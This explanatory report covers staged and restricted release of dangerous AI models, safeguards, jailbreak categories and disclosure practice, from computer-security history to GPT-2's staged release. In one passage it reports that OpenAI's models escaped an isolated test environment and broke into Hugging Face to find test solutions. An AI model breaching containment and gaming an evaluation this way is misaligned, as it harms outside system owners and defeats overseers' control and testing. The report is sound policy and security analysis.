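# Staged and Restricted Release of Dangerous AI Models, and the Disclosure of Misuse and Unauthorised Access

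## What staged release, restricted access and disclosure mean

Staged release means making an artificial intelligence (AI) model available in steps, to more users or in stronger versions, with a pause between steps to learn what people do with it. In a restricted release, the model goes only to users whom the developer or a government has approved. Companies use either approach when they judge a model too dangerous to release to everyone at once, usually because it could help someone break into computers or make a biological weapon. Disclosure means telling others when protections fail, when outsiders gain access to restricted models, or when models break into other organisations' systems. All three have happened, and each time the company responsible has to decide whom to tell and how soon.

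### How a model reaches its users

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as the parameters that define how the model behaves. It matters who has the file because anyone with it and enough computing power can run the model.

With a hosted service, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and people use the model through a website or an app. An application programming interface (API) works the same way, except that customers' own software sends the requests. Some APIs offer extras such as fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's examples. The third option is to publish the weights for download. People often call such a model "open source", but Özcan and colleagues prefer "open-weight" because many developers who publish weights withhold the training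 data or the full code needed to rebuild the model from scratch.

A developer can withdraw a hosted service or an API because every request passes through servers it controls. On 12 June 2026 the US company Anthropic shut off its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all users after the US government placed export controls on them. By 1 July it had restored access to Fable 5 for the public and to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

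A developer cannot fully withdraw a model once its files are published. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that download sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still run it or post it elsewhere. The developer cannot make those users install a fix, and they can remove the protections by retraining the model on harmful examples or deleting the code that blocks misuse. Licence terms are a weak substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes that the licence forbade.

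Withdrawing a hosted model ends further use but cannot take back what users have already obtained, and it works only while the weights stay secret. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, intending to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

Some developers now decide separately whether to host a model and whether to release its weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026 requiring a second approval before it releases the weights of a model cleared for its hosted service. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available for download and with leading closed models. The rationale for such comparisons is that releasing a model's weights adds little danger if an equally capable model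 is already freely available. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of releases, each only slightly riskier than the last, can add up to a large increase in risk.

### From fully closed to fully open

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, arranged the options for releasing a model on a scale of six levels. The table's examples come from that paper and show how each developer first released its system.

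| Level | What outsiders receive | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over a period | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own interface | Midjourney |
| API | Requests from the user's own software | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other components | Meta's OPT-175B |
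| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

Outsiders can audit and study a system more thoroughly towards the open end, but the developer has less control over the risks. The single line is a slight simplification, because staging concerns timing and can apply to any route. Solaiman also treats gating, or choosing who gets access, as a further choice that a developer can add to a hosted service, an API or a download. Gating a download is unreliable, since an approved user can pass the file on.

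A developer that keeps a model's weights private can limit who has access, which functions they can use, how much they can use them and when access starts. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists such limits as emergency tools, but most of them work equally well at launch.

Developers can control who has access by blocking known abusers, or by admitting only vetted users (people or organisations whose identity and purpose the developer has checked). They can also limit functions, for example by switching off web browsing or fine-tuning, filtering certain answers, or forbidding whole areas of use. Limits on the amount of use matter too, because loosening them can create new risks. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly cap on requests. Autonomous agents that used to stall several minutes into each hour can now run without a break, which makes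 them practical, and some people then use them for political destabilisation and to steal trade secrets. Limits on timing define staged release. A full shutdown hurts customers who have built products on the model, which is one reason to have finer controls ready. O'Brien and colleagues add that these restrictions are largely unenforceable for open models.

Developers combine these limits. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which Anthropic offered to the public with strong protections as Fable 5 and to a small group of approved partners with fewer protections as Mythos 5. For models with hacking skills, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes three settings of increasing strictness. Developers would promote access to low-risk abilities, manage access to riskier ones through identity checks and fine-grained controls, and deny access to the most dangerous ones by default. Even at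 the strictest setting, a few selected defenders would normally get access, because the aim is to put defenders ahead of attackers.

### Dual use

An ability is dual use when it can serve both protective and harmful ends. Suppose a model can read the code of a hospital's booking system and find an error that exposes patient records. The hospital's programmer could ask it to find such errors in order to repair the code, and a thief could type the same request in order to steal the records.

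In biology, a vaccine researcher whose virus culture keeps dying needs to know which step of the laboratory procedure is at fault, and so does a person trying to grow a pathogen as a weapon. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. They also stress that the resulting danger is uncertain, because an attacker would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and do difficult work by hand.

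In July 2026, after an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company's staff asked commercial models to analyse the attacker's commands, but the providers' protections blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that these protections could not tell an incident responder from an attacker. The staff did the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Rules based only on the content of a request will keep blocking defenders in this way, which is the practical argument for checking who is asking.

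### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to prevent misuse of a deployed model. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests. A smaller AI system, called a safety classifier, checks requests and answers as they pass and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Staff and software review past use for suspicious patterns, and account checks prevent some people from getting access at all. Developers combine these measures because each one sometimes fails.

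Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to err on the side of caution. They block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin, so that a small error in judgement will let through something from that band and nothing worse. This means that some legitimate users are refused. When Anthropic tightened its classifier for Fable 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged that the change would flag more harmless coding requests.

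A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic describes a minor jailbreak as one that reaches only into the safety margin, a narrow harmful jailbreak as one that unblocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks a whole class of them. "Universal" refers to the range of requests that succeed, not to whether the technique works on other companies' models. How much a jailbreak matters also depends on its capability gain, which is how much it adds to what an attacker could already do with available tools. Companies began to include such considerations in severity grades in mid-2026.

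No developer has shown that its safeguards cannot fail, and Anthropic thinks full robustness is probably impossible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers.

### Two senses of unauthorised access

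One kind of unauthorised access is the use of a restricted model without permission. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, described a group that had been using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had reserved for selected organisations, with the help of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating. This kind of access differs from jailbreaking, because such a group need not jailbreak the model, and most people who jailbreak a public model have valid accounts.

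In the other sense, the model is the intruder, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that, while it was testing its own models' hacking ability, they escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions in its database.

Who needs a warning depends on whether people gained unauthorised access to a model or a model gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In the first case, the developer is the first victim, and others are harmed only if the people with access use the model against them. A model that enters outside systems has already harmed their owners, who may not know it.

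### Five dates

Incidents can be compared using five dates: when the event happened, when the company discovered it, and when the company notified those affected, the government and the public. A disclosure interval is the number of days between the company discovering the event and notifying one of these parties. Each incident therefore has three disclosure intervals, none of which includes the time between the event and its discovery.

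In an invented case, a stranger uses a contractor's stolen password on 3 March to log in to a restricted model and reads documents that three customers had uploaded. The company finds out on 12 May.

| Step | Date | Days since discovery | Days since event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event | 3 March | – | 0 |
| Discovery by the company | 12 May | 0 | 70 |
| Notice to government | 13 May | 1 | 71 |
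| Notice to the public | 15 May | 3 | 73 |
| Notice to the three customers | 9 June | 28 | 98 |

The company could truthfully announce that it had alerted the government within a day of discovering the break-in and the public within three days. Customers waited four weeks after the discovery, and fourteen weeks after the break-in, to be told that the documents were theirs, and they could have read about the break-in in a newspaper before then. A regulator who looked only at how quickly the company told the government would call it prompt. The 70 days before discovery were a failure of detection, which a rule that starts the clock at discovery would not address.

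Discovery is also the easiest date to dispute. A company may count from the first alarm or from the day its investigators confirmed what had happened, and the later date shortens every interval counted from discovery. Public disclosure can also come before the investigation is finished. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion that it had detected earlier that week and had already reported to law enforcement. It was still working out whether the intrusion had affected any customer's data, and so whom else it had to notify.

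### The costs of restriction and of early disclosure

Restriction keeps a dangerous ability away from some attackers, but also from most defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that attackers may get similar tools anyway, from open models or by theft, while organisations without access grow more exposed. How long a restriction protects anyone therefore depends on how far open models lag behind. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, tests by the British government's AI Security Institute put two recent open models level with closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. The gap may differ for other abilities, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 12 months. On these figures, restriction delays attackers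 by months, which is useful if the people with early access use that time to repair software that everyone else relies on.

It also gives the developer power, because the company that decides who may use the strongest tools influences which firms and countries benefit from them. Solaiman regards this concentration of power as one of the main arguments for openness. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators, rather than developers, should administer the tiers of access. Those decisions would then be made by a body answerable to the public, but it would still control who gets access.

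Early disclosure also carries risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers cannot safely publish a powerful jailbreak before the developer has fixed the flaw, since anyone could use it in the meantime. In computer security, people who know of a flaw handle this with an embargo, an agreed period during which they keep it from the public. Even a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes had been published but not yet delivered to users. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object to confidentiality agreements that never expire, because these leave policymakers and the public unable to judge how often safeguards fail or how fast companies fix them.

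A company that discloses an incident early may also get facts wrong or leave them out. When Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, it did not know which model had attacked it, and considered a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers in findings it labelled preliminary. On 28 July it added that they had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The 16 July notice was still useful because Hugging Face advised its users in it to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity, which they could do without knowing who the intruder was.

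## Before 2019: what computer security learned about when to disclose

Software companies and the people who find flaws in their products have argued for decades over whether to warn users before a repair exists. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break into a program or misuse it, and a patch is the update that repairs it. If the finder publishes a vulnerability before the patch is ready, users can take precautions, but attackers learn of it too. If the finder waits, users stay exposed to anyone who already knows, and the company has less reason to hurry.

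### From secrecy to deadlines

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has received vulnerability reports and passed them to vendors since 1988. In its early years it generally said nothing publicly until the vendor had a patch, and some vendors took a very long time. Some researchers turned to full disclosure, posting flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq whether or not a patch existed, sometimes with working attack code. They argued that publicity made vendors act.

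CERT/CC took a position between the two camps in October 2000, when it announced on Bugtraq that it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, with or without a patch (CERT/CC, 2000). Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has this rule. The date can move if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or if the fix requires changing an established standard. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that waiting 45 days for a vendor's fix helped the "bad guys", who did not need that long. He also conceded that CERT/CC could not satisfy both camps.

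In this compromise, called coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and the public after an agreed period. Without that deadline, a vendor could postpone publication indefinitely.

Google created Project Zero in 2014 to look for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. The team gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and it soon published flaws in Apple and Microsoft products when those companies missed the deadline. After the resulting dispute, it added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already scheduled a patch, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). Security Magazine, citing Google, wrote that by 2020 vendors were meeting the deadline for 97.7% of the flaws the team reported.

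Later changes dealt with the time users take to install a patch. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* reported that the team would wait a further 30 days before publishing technical details. In July 2025 the team also began to announce the vendor, the product and the end date of the 90 days within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, explained that a chip maker may issue a patch long before the companies that use its chips pass it on to their customers. The early notice is meant to shorten that delay. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) said he had "mixed feelings" about the change. It shows that a finder can announce that a flaw exists on one date and explain how to exploit it on another.

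### One coordinated disclosure, step by step

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a home router and the manufacturer does not answer emails. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes what happens next. The dates in this example are invented.

1. On 1 March the researcher sends CERT/CC a report and asks for help.
2. CERT/CC checks whether the report is correct and decides whether to take the case.
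3. On 4 March it first tries to contact the manufacturer. The 45 days run from this attempt, so a manufacturer cannot stop the clock by staying silent. Publication falls on 18 April.
4. The manufacturer works on a patch. It can ask for a different date, and CERT/CC may agree.
5. Between 4 and 11 April, CERT/CC sends the manufacturer and the researcher a draft of its public notice. The draft carries a CVE number, an identifier from a shared public list of vulnerabilities, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw.
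6. On 18 April CERT/CC may publish its notice, and the manufacturer and the researcher usually publish their own. The flaw then gets an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

By default the researcher accepts CERT/CC's disclosure policy, and CERT/CC has the last word on what appears on its own site.

Database entries usually include a severity score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The basic score combines how easy the flaw is to exploit with how much damage it can do to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data. Under version 3.1, a flaw that gives complete control to anyone on the internet, with no password and no action by the victim, scores 9.8. If the attacker must already have an ordinary account on the machine, the score drops to 7.8. The basic score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, so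 it is a poor guide to urgency on its own. In 2026 AI companies borrowed the idea of a severity scale to grade jailbreaks.

### Faster patches, and more attacks

Advocates of disclosure claim that it makes vendors patch sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) tested this claim. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) describes an early version of that work, which used CERT/CC's notices and a second vulnerability database. The early version found that vendors released patches sooner when disclosure came early, and that they responded faster to flaws disclosed by CERT/CC. The CERT/CC result is harder to interpret because the centre may have handled more serious flaws. Project Zero's 97.7% figure is also consistent with the claim, but it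 has no comparison group.

The 2006 study modelled the attackers' side. An attacker who tries *k* machines at random expects to break into *k* × *n* × (1 − *θ*) of them, where *n* is the share of machines with the flaw and *θ* is the share of those that have the patch. With 1,000 attempts, a flaw on 20% of machines and patches on half of those, the attacker gets into 100. An attack is worthwhile if these break-ins bring in more than the cost of the attempts plus the cost of writing or obtaining the attack code. Publishing a flaw lowers the cost of the code, but it also leads some users to take precautions, which lowers *n*. A patch raises *θ*, but attackers can study it to learn what it repairs, which also lowers the cost of the code. Theory alone therefore does not determine whether attacks increase or decrease.

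To measure how disclosure and patching affect attacks, Arora and colleagues used honeypots, which are computers with no legitimate users, so any traffic reaching them is suspect. They recorded traffic at 14 honeypots during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, then searched it for attacks on 328 randomly chosen vulnerabilities. In a simple before-and-after comparison, with vulnerabilities that were still secret as the control group, publishing a vulnerability without a patch added about 0.74 attacks per machine per day. Patching one that was already public removed about 0.48. Patching a secret one added 0.25, although the margin of error includes zero.

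These numbers are fragile because only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks and the results depend on how the analysis treats time. In a regression that ignored the passage of time, patching a public flaw increased attacks, but when the researchers accounted for time since publication and since the patch, patching again reduced them. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation. A simpler measure, the average time to the first attack, was 40 days when a flaw was published without a patch and 16 days when it was published with one. Attackers seem to have used information from the patches, much as the open-weight model GLM 5.3 did with Firefox's patches in 2026.

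Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared full and coordinated disclosure using a much larger data set, 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. In an article for the LSE Business Review, they reported that attacks both started and ended sooner after full disclosure, while the total number was about the same. They took the earlier end as a sign that defenders had deployed countermeasures faster. If that is right, full disclosure suits organisations that can react within days and hurts those that need months. Mitra and Ransbotham warn that weaker and poorer groups may bear more of the harm.

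This evidence supports having some deadline, but it doesn't identify 45 or 90 days as the right one. Arora and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which two of them concluded that neither secrecy nor instant disclosure is best, and that a policymaker can push vendors to patch by shortening the period of secrecy.

### Telling the victims of data breaches

People whose personal records have been stolen can freeze their credit or warn their bank, but only if they know about the theft. Between 2003 and 2018, all fifty US states passed laws requiring organisations to tell the people affected. Legislators also hoped the expense and embarrassment of sending these notices would push firms to improve their security.

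Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. They used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. States adopted the laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in states that had a law with changes in those that did not yet have one. An earlier version using data up to 2007 estimated a 2% reduction, as Schneier reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, and a later draft estimated 5.7%.

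Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, used about twenty years of complaints to study the laws' provisions separately. For each state that adopted a provision, Kesari estimated what would have happened without it, using a weighted average of other states that closely matched the state's earlier identity-theft figures.

| Provision | Change in identity-theft reports |
| --- | --- |
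| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Duty to notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Duty to notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed time limit for notifying consumers | −9.3% |
| Right of consumers to sue | −3.4% |
| Duty covers encrypted data if the thief can decode it | −11.5% |
| No exemption for breaches the firm judges low-risk | +4.9% |

Kesari concludes that notifying bodies with more expertise and resources than the average consumer helps. The time-limit estimate deserves less confidence than its size suggests, because the blended states matched the real ones worst for that provision. Most of those limits were 45, 60 or 90 days, so the result is weak evidence about the much shorter deadlines in recent AI laws. People may ignore notices when they get too many, a worry that Romanosky and colleagues had already recorded, and this could help explain the rise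 in the last row. Extra notices may also have led more victims to complain, though Kesari found little evidence for that.

Other researchers disagree. Kesari notes that Sullivan and Maniff, using a different method and data up to 2015, found that time limits and encryption rules increased identity theft. In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023), Greenwood and Vaaler found that the number and size of breaches did not fall after the laws, and that misuse of the stolen data did not fall in the longer term. Breach counts are hard to interpret because, as Romanosky and colleagues point out, laws that force firms to report breaches also make more of them visible. The two sets of findings are partly compatible, because victims and banks could limit the damage from a breach even if firms did nothing to prevent the next one. That does not explain the finding on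 misuse, however, and *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question far from settled.

### What disclosure costs the company

Fear of serious damage from breach announcements might lead companies to invest in security, or to hide breaches. Economists measure this damage with event studies. They predict a company's share price from movements in the rest of the market, and treat the difference between the predicted and actual price as the effect of the news. Romanosky and colleagues cite an early study by Acquisti and others that found share prices fell 0.6% on the day of disclosure, but that the effect soon faded. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, applied the method to software flaws and found that vendors lost market value when flaws in their products became public.

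Newer work casts some doubt on the general effect. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, examined incidents from 2012 to 2022 and found an average fall of 0.89%, which was clearly significant by the usual tests. But an incident at one firm can move the shares of similar firms, and prices become more volatile around such news. After they corrected for both, the overall effect was no longer statistically significant. Data breaches were an exception, with an average fall of 1.3%, and firms in the health sector lost 5.2%. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, likewise found larger falls at firms that people expect to guard their privacy. Investors seem to punish the loss of sensitive data more than incidents in general.

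Event studies of this kind measure the reaction to bad news, and cannot show whether a company does better by announcing it before somebody else does. The closest evidence concerns openness about security in general. Gordon, Loeb and Sohail, as described by Maréchal and colleagues, compared 1,641 firms that voluntarily published information about their security with 19,266 that did not. The open firms tended to have higher market values, but this may be because well-run firms are more willing to talk about their security. Robin Pennington, who co-wrote a paper on whether such disclosures protect firms when a competitor suffers a breach, told CPO Magazine that firms should be completely transparent about risks.

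Delaying disclosure also creates a risk of insider trading, since insiders know about an incident before investors do. Kesari cites research by Mitts and Talley that found signs of such trading before companies disclosed security incidents.

### What carries over to AI

A fix to a hosted AI model, unlike a fix to an open-weight one, is made on the developer's servers and reaches every user at once, so it doesn't need the extra 30 days that Project Zero allows for installing patches.

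Correcting a faulty line of code usually removes the bug for good, but a developer who blocks one jailbreak may soon face a reworded version of it. Google has declined to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks partly because it thinks repairing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if they are right, publishing a jailbreak's exact prompt after 90 days is riskier than publishing a patched bug, since a small change to the prompt might make it work again. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that researchers describe their findings in general terms once a fix is in place or a set period has passed, and keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential.

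A single jailbreak may also work on models from several companies. CERT/CC has long coordinated repairs among several vendors, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar body to notify all the affected AI developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under one embargo. The non-disclosure agreements in some AI companies' reward programmes leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company. In July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process, though it depends on AI companies choosing to take part.

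The breach studies are relevant to the 2025 and 2026 laws that require AI developers to report incidents, but mainly where the people who learn of an incident can act on it. Unlike victims of a data breach, most of the public can do very little about a jailbreak in a company's chatbot, while a rival developer can test its own models for the same weakness that day.

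## 2019 to 2022: the staged release of GPT-2 and the first controlled access

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version. It called the decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a computer security term that means the same as coordinated disclosure. AI researchers normally shared their trained models, and Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* described OpenAI as the first major research group known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons.

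OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, the model could continue it for a page or more. About half its attempts on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable, but it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages in bulk. OpenAI was not sure the decision was right, and it acknowledged that other groups could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first, and to give researchers time to discuss what they should publish.

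### Four sizes in nine months

In its February announcement, OpenAI gave no schedule for releasing the full model but promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The company had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, and the larger ones wrote more coherent text.

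| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, a simple detector and part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release so far and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

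OpenAI planned to learn from each size before releasing the next. In May, it considered how easily people could get coherent text out of each version, how soon others would publish something similar, what people were already doing with the smaller model, and how much demand existed for good uses. In August, it added that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, or a finding by one of its research partners, could still change its plan to release the largest one, but it did not specify how much misuse that would take.

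In an early case of restricted release, OpenAI gave four research groups access to larger versions of GPT-2 before the public had them: Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies that studies terrorism. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the process, summarised the sharing agreement. A partner could use the model only for approved research, could not pass it on, and had to report to OpenAI every four weeks. It also had to submit any paper for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds.

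A developer that picks its own reviewers in this way may get lenient ones. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) noted the concern that partners would fear losing access if they published unflattering results, and proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access.

### What the studies found

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the non-profit Politiwatch tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. In their first experiment, a person picked the best few stories from each batch, as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported in August that, in one group of readers, 72% judged the GPT-2 stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles.

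The second experiment used no human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all starting from the first sentence of a *Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program stripped out stray text such as advertisements. For each version, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added up the three ratings and rescaled the total from 1 to 10, so a reader who gave 3 on every question produced a score of 7.

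The average was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the 774-million version and the full model was not statistically significant, although the full model's best stories scored higher. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Some suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that a machine had written the story.

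OpenAI cited the small final increase, from 6.72 to 6.91, as a reason to release the full model. The argument is reasonable, but it compares the full model with one that OpenAI had released three months earlier. The increase from the 355-million version was more than four times as large. Bengio and colleagues later warned that small steps can add up.

Software recognised GPT-2's text better than people did, but its advantage depended on how the model selected words. Solaiman and colleagues tested a simple classifier on an even mix of human and GPT-2 text, where guessing would be right half the time. When GPT-2 selected from all possible words, the classifier was right 88% of the time for the smallest version and 74% for the largest. When GPT-2 selected from only the 40 likeliest words, those figures rose to 97% and 93%. Other researchers found that people had more trouble spotting this second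 kind of text, so a forger who used it to fool readers would be easier for software to detect.

OpenAI's best detector was about 95% accurate on text from the full GPT-2 model. A detector with that accuracy can wrongly flag more posts than it catches. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day, 10,000 of them machine-written, and its detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 written by people. OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. At 99.9%, the website would wrongly flag 990 posts.

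The Middlebury researchers studied how extremists could use GPT-2. They fine-tuned it on four collections of writing (white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist) and generated about 50 texts from each model, a small sample. Most of the texts kept to the ideology and vocabulary of their sources. A detector that the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built for their own model, Grover, missed most of the generated texts. But it almost never mislabelled human writing, so even a few flagged posts from one account would be grounds for suspicion.

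OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. Solaiman and colleagues found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but no sign of anyone writing the code to do it, and the talk had died down by mid-May. They attributed the talk to press coverage, so OpenAI's own announcement had probably drawn the attention of some of the people the company was worried about.

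This evidence covers amateurs much better than it covers governments and organised criminals, who rarely plan in public. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The lack of misuse also doesn't show that the delay prevented any, because it is equally consistent with GPT-2 never having been very dangerous.

### The objections, and OpenAI's replies

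Many researchers held that view from the start. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that the reaction of academics who work on language was "largely (but not exclusively) negative".

Much of the anger was about journalists learning of the model before researchers did. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance, on condition that they waited until 14 February to publish. Matt Gardner, a language researcher quoted by The Next Web, complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers Gardner knew of had. Anima Anandkumar, another AI researcher, accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. By the time OpenAI replied, newspapers had told their readers to brace for a "robot apocalypse". OpenAI said that it was unsure whether GPT-2 was dangerous and had never claimed to know, and that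 its concern was with text generators in general. Jack Clark, its policy director, said the aim was to start a conversation about who should assess such risks and how.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of dangers instead of a risk assessment and denied independent researchers the means to check it. It asked OpenAI to give academics the full model. The partnerships announced in May met this request for four institutions. In October, an article in Lawfare credited OpenAI for these partnerships, because secrecy usually favours large research organisations over small ones and sharing with trusted outsiders reduces that advantage.

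The EFF also rejected the comparison with responsible disclosure, which relies on a vendor fixing the flaw and on a set publication date. No vendor could fix the public's willingness to believe fake news, and in February OpenAI had set no date. The objection about the date no longer applied after OpenAI released the full model in November, though it published only part of the training data. There was still no vendor to fix the problem, but the sample texts and detectors gave other researchers material for building defences during the delay.

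Others thought OpenAI had exaggerated what it had built. Zachary Lipton, who runs the machine-learning blog Approximately Correct, thought GPT-2 was good but ordinary work that any of dozens of laboratories might produce within a month or two, so withholding it would achieve nothing. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, pointed out in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that the unicorns in OpenAI's showcase story had one horn in one sentence and four in the next.

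Zhang mainly argued that secrecy suits destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but not deceptive ones. Knowing about the atom bomb doesn't protect anyone from fallout, but people who know about Photoshop are harder to fool with a doctored photograph. Zhang therefore thought the best defence against fake text was to make everyone aware of it, and that OpenAI should commit to a release date if it wanted a delay. A reply in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, countered that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The Cornell results partly support both sides. Zhang had judged that none of the published samples was good enough to misuse, but readers later believed selected stories nearly as often as real ones. In the second experiment, which used unselected stories, no reader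 suggested that a machine had written them, which supports Zhang's view that the public needed to be made aware of fake text.

### Two students copy the model

In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, six months after OpenAI announced the model and about three months before it released the original. Neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they adapted the published code for Grover, recreated OpenAI's training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and trained the model on computing power donated by Google, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. On most standard tests their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2.

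They said they published because many others could do the same, and because a large model was the best available tool for detecting text from similar models. OpenAI's results count against the second reason. A detector built on RoBERTa, a model that cannot easily write text, did better than one built on a GPT-2 of the same size. Researchers also needed only samples of the full model's output to train a detector, and OpenAI had supplied those in May.

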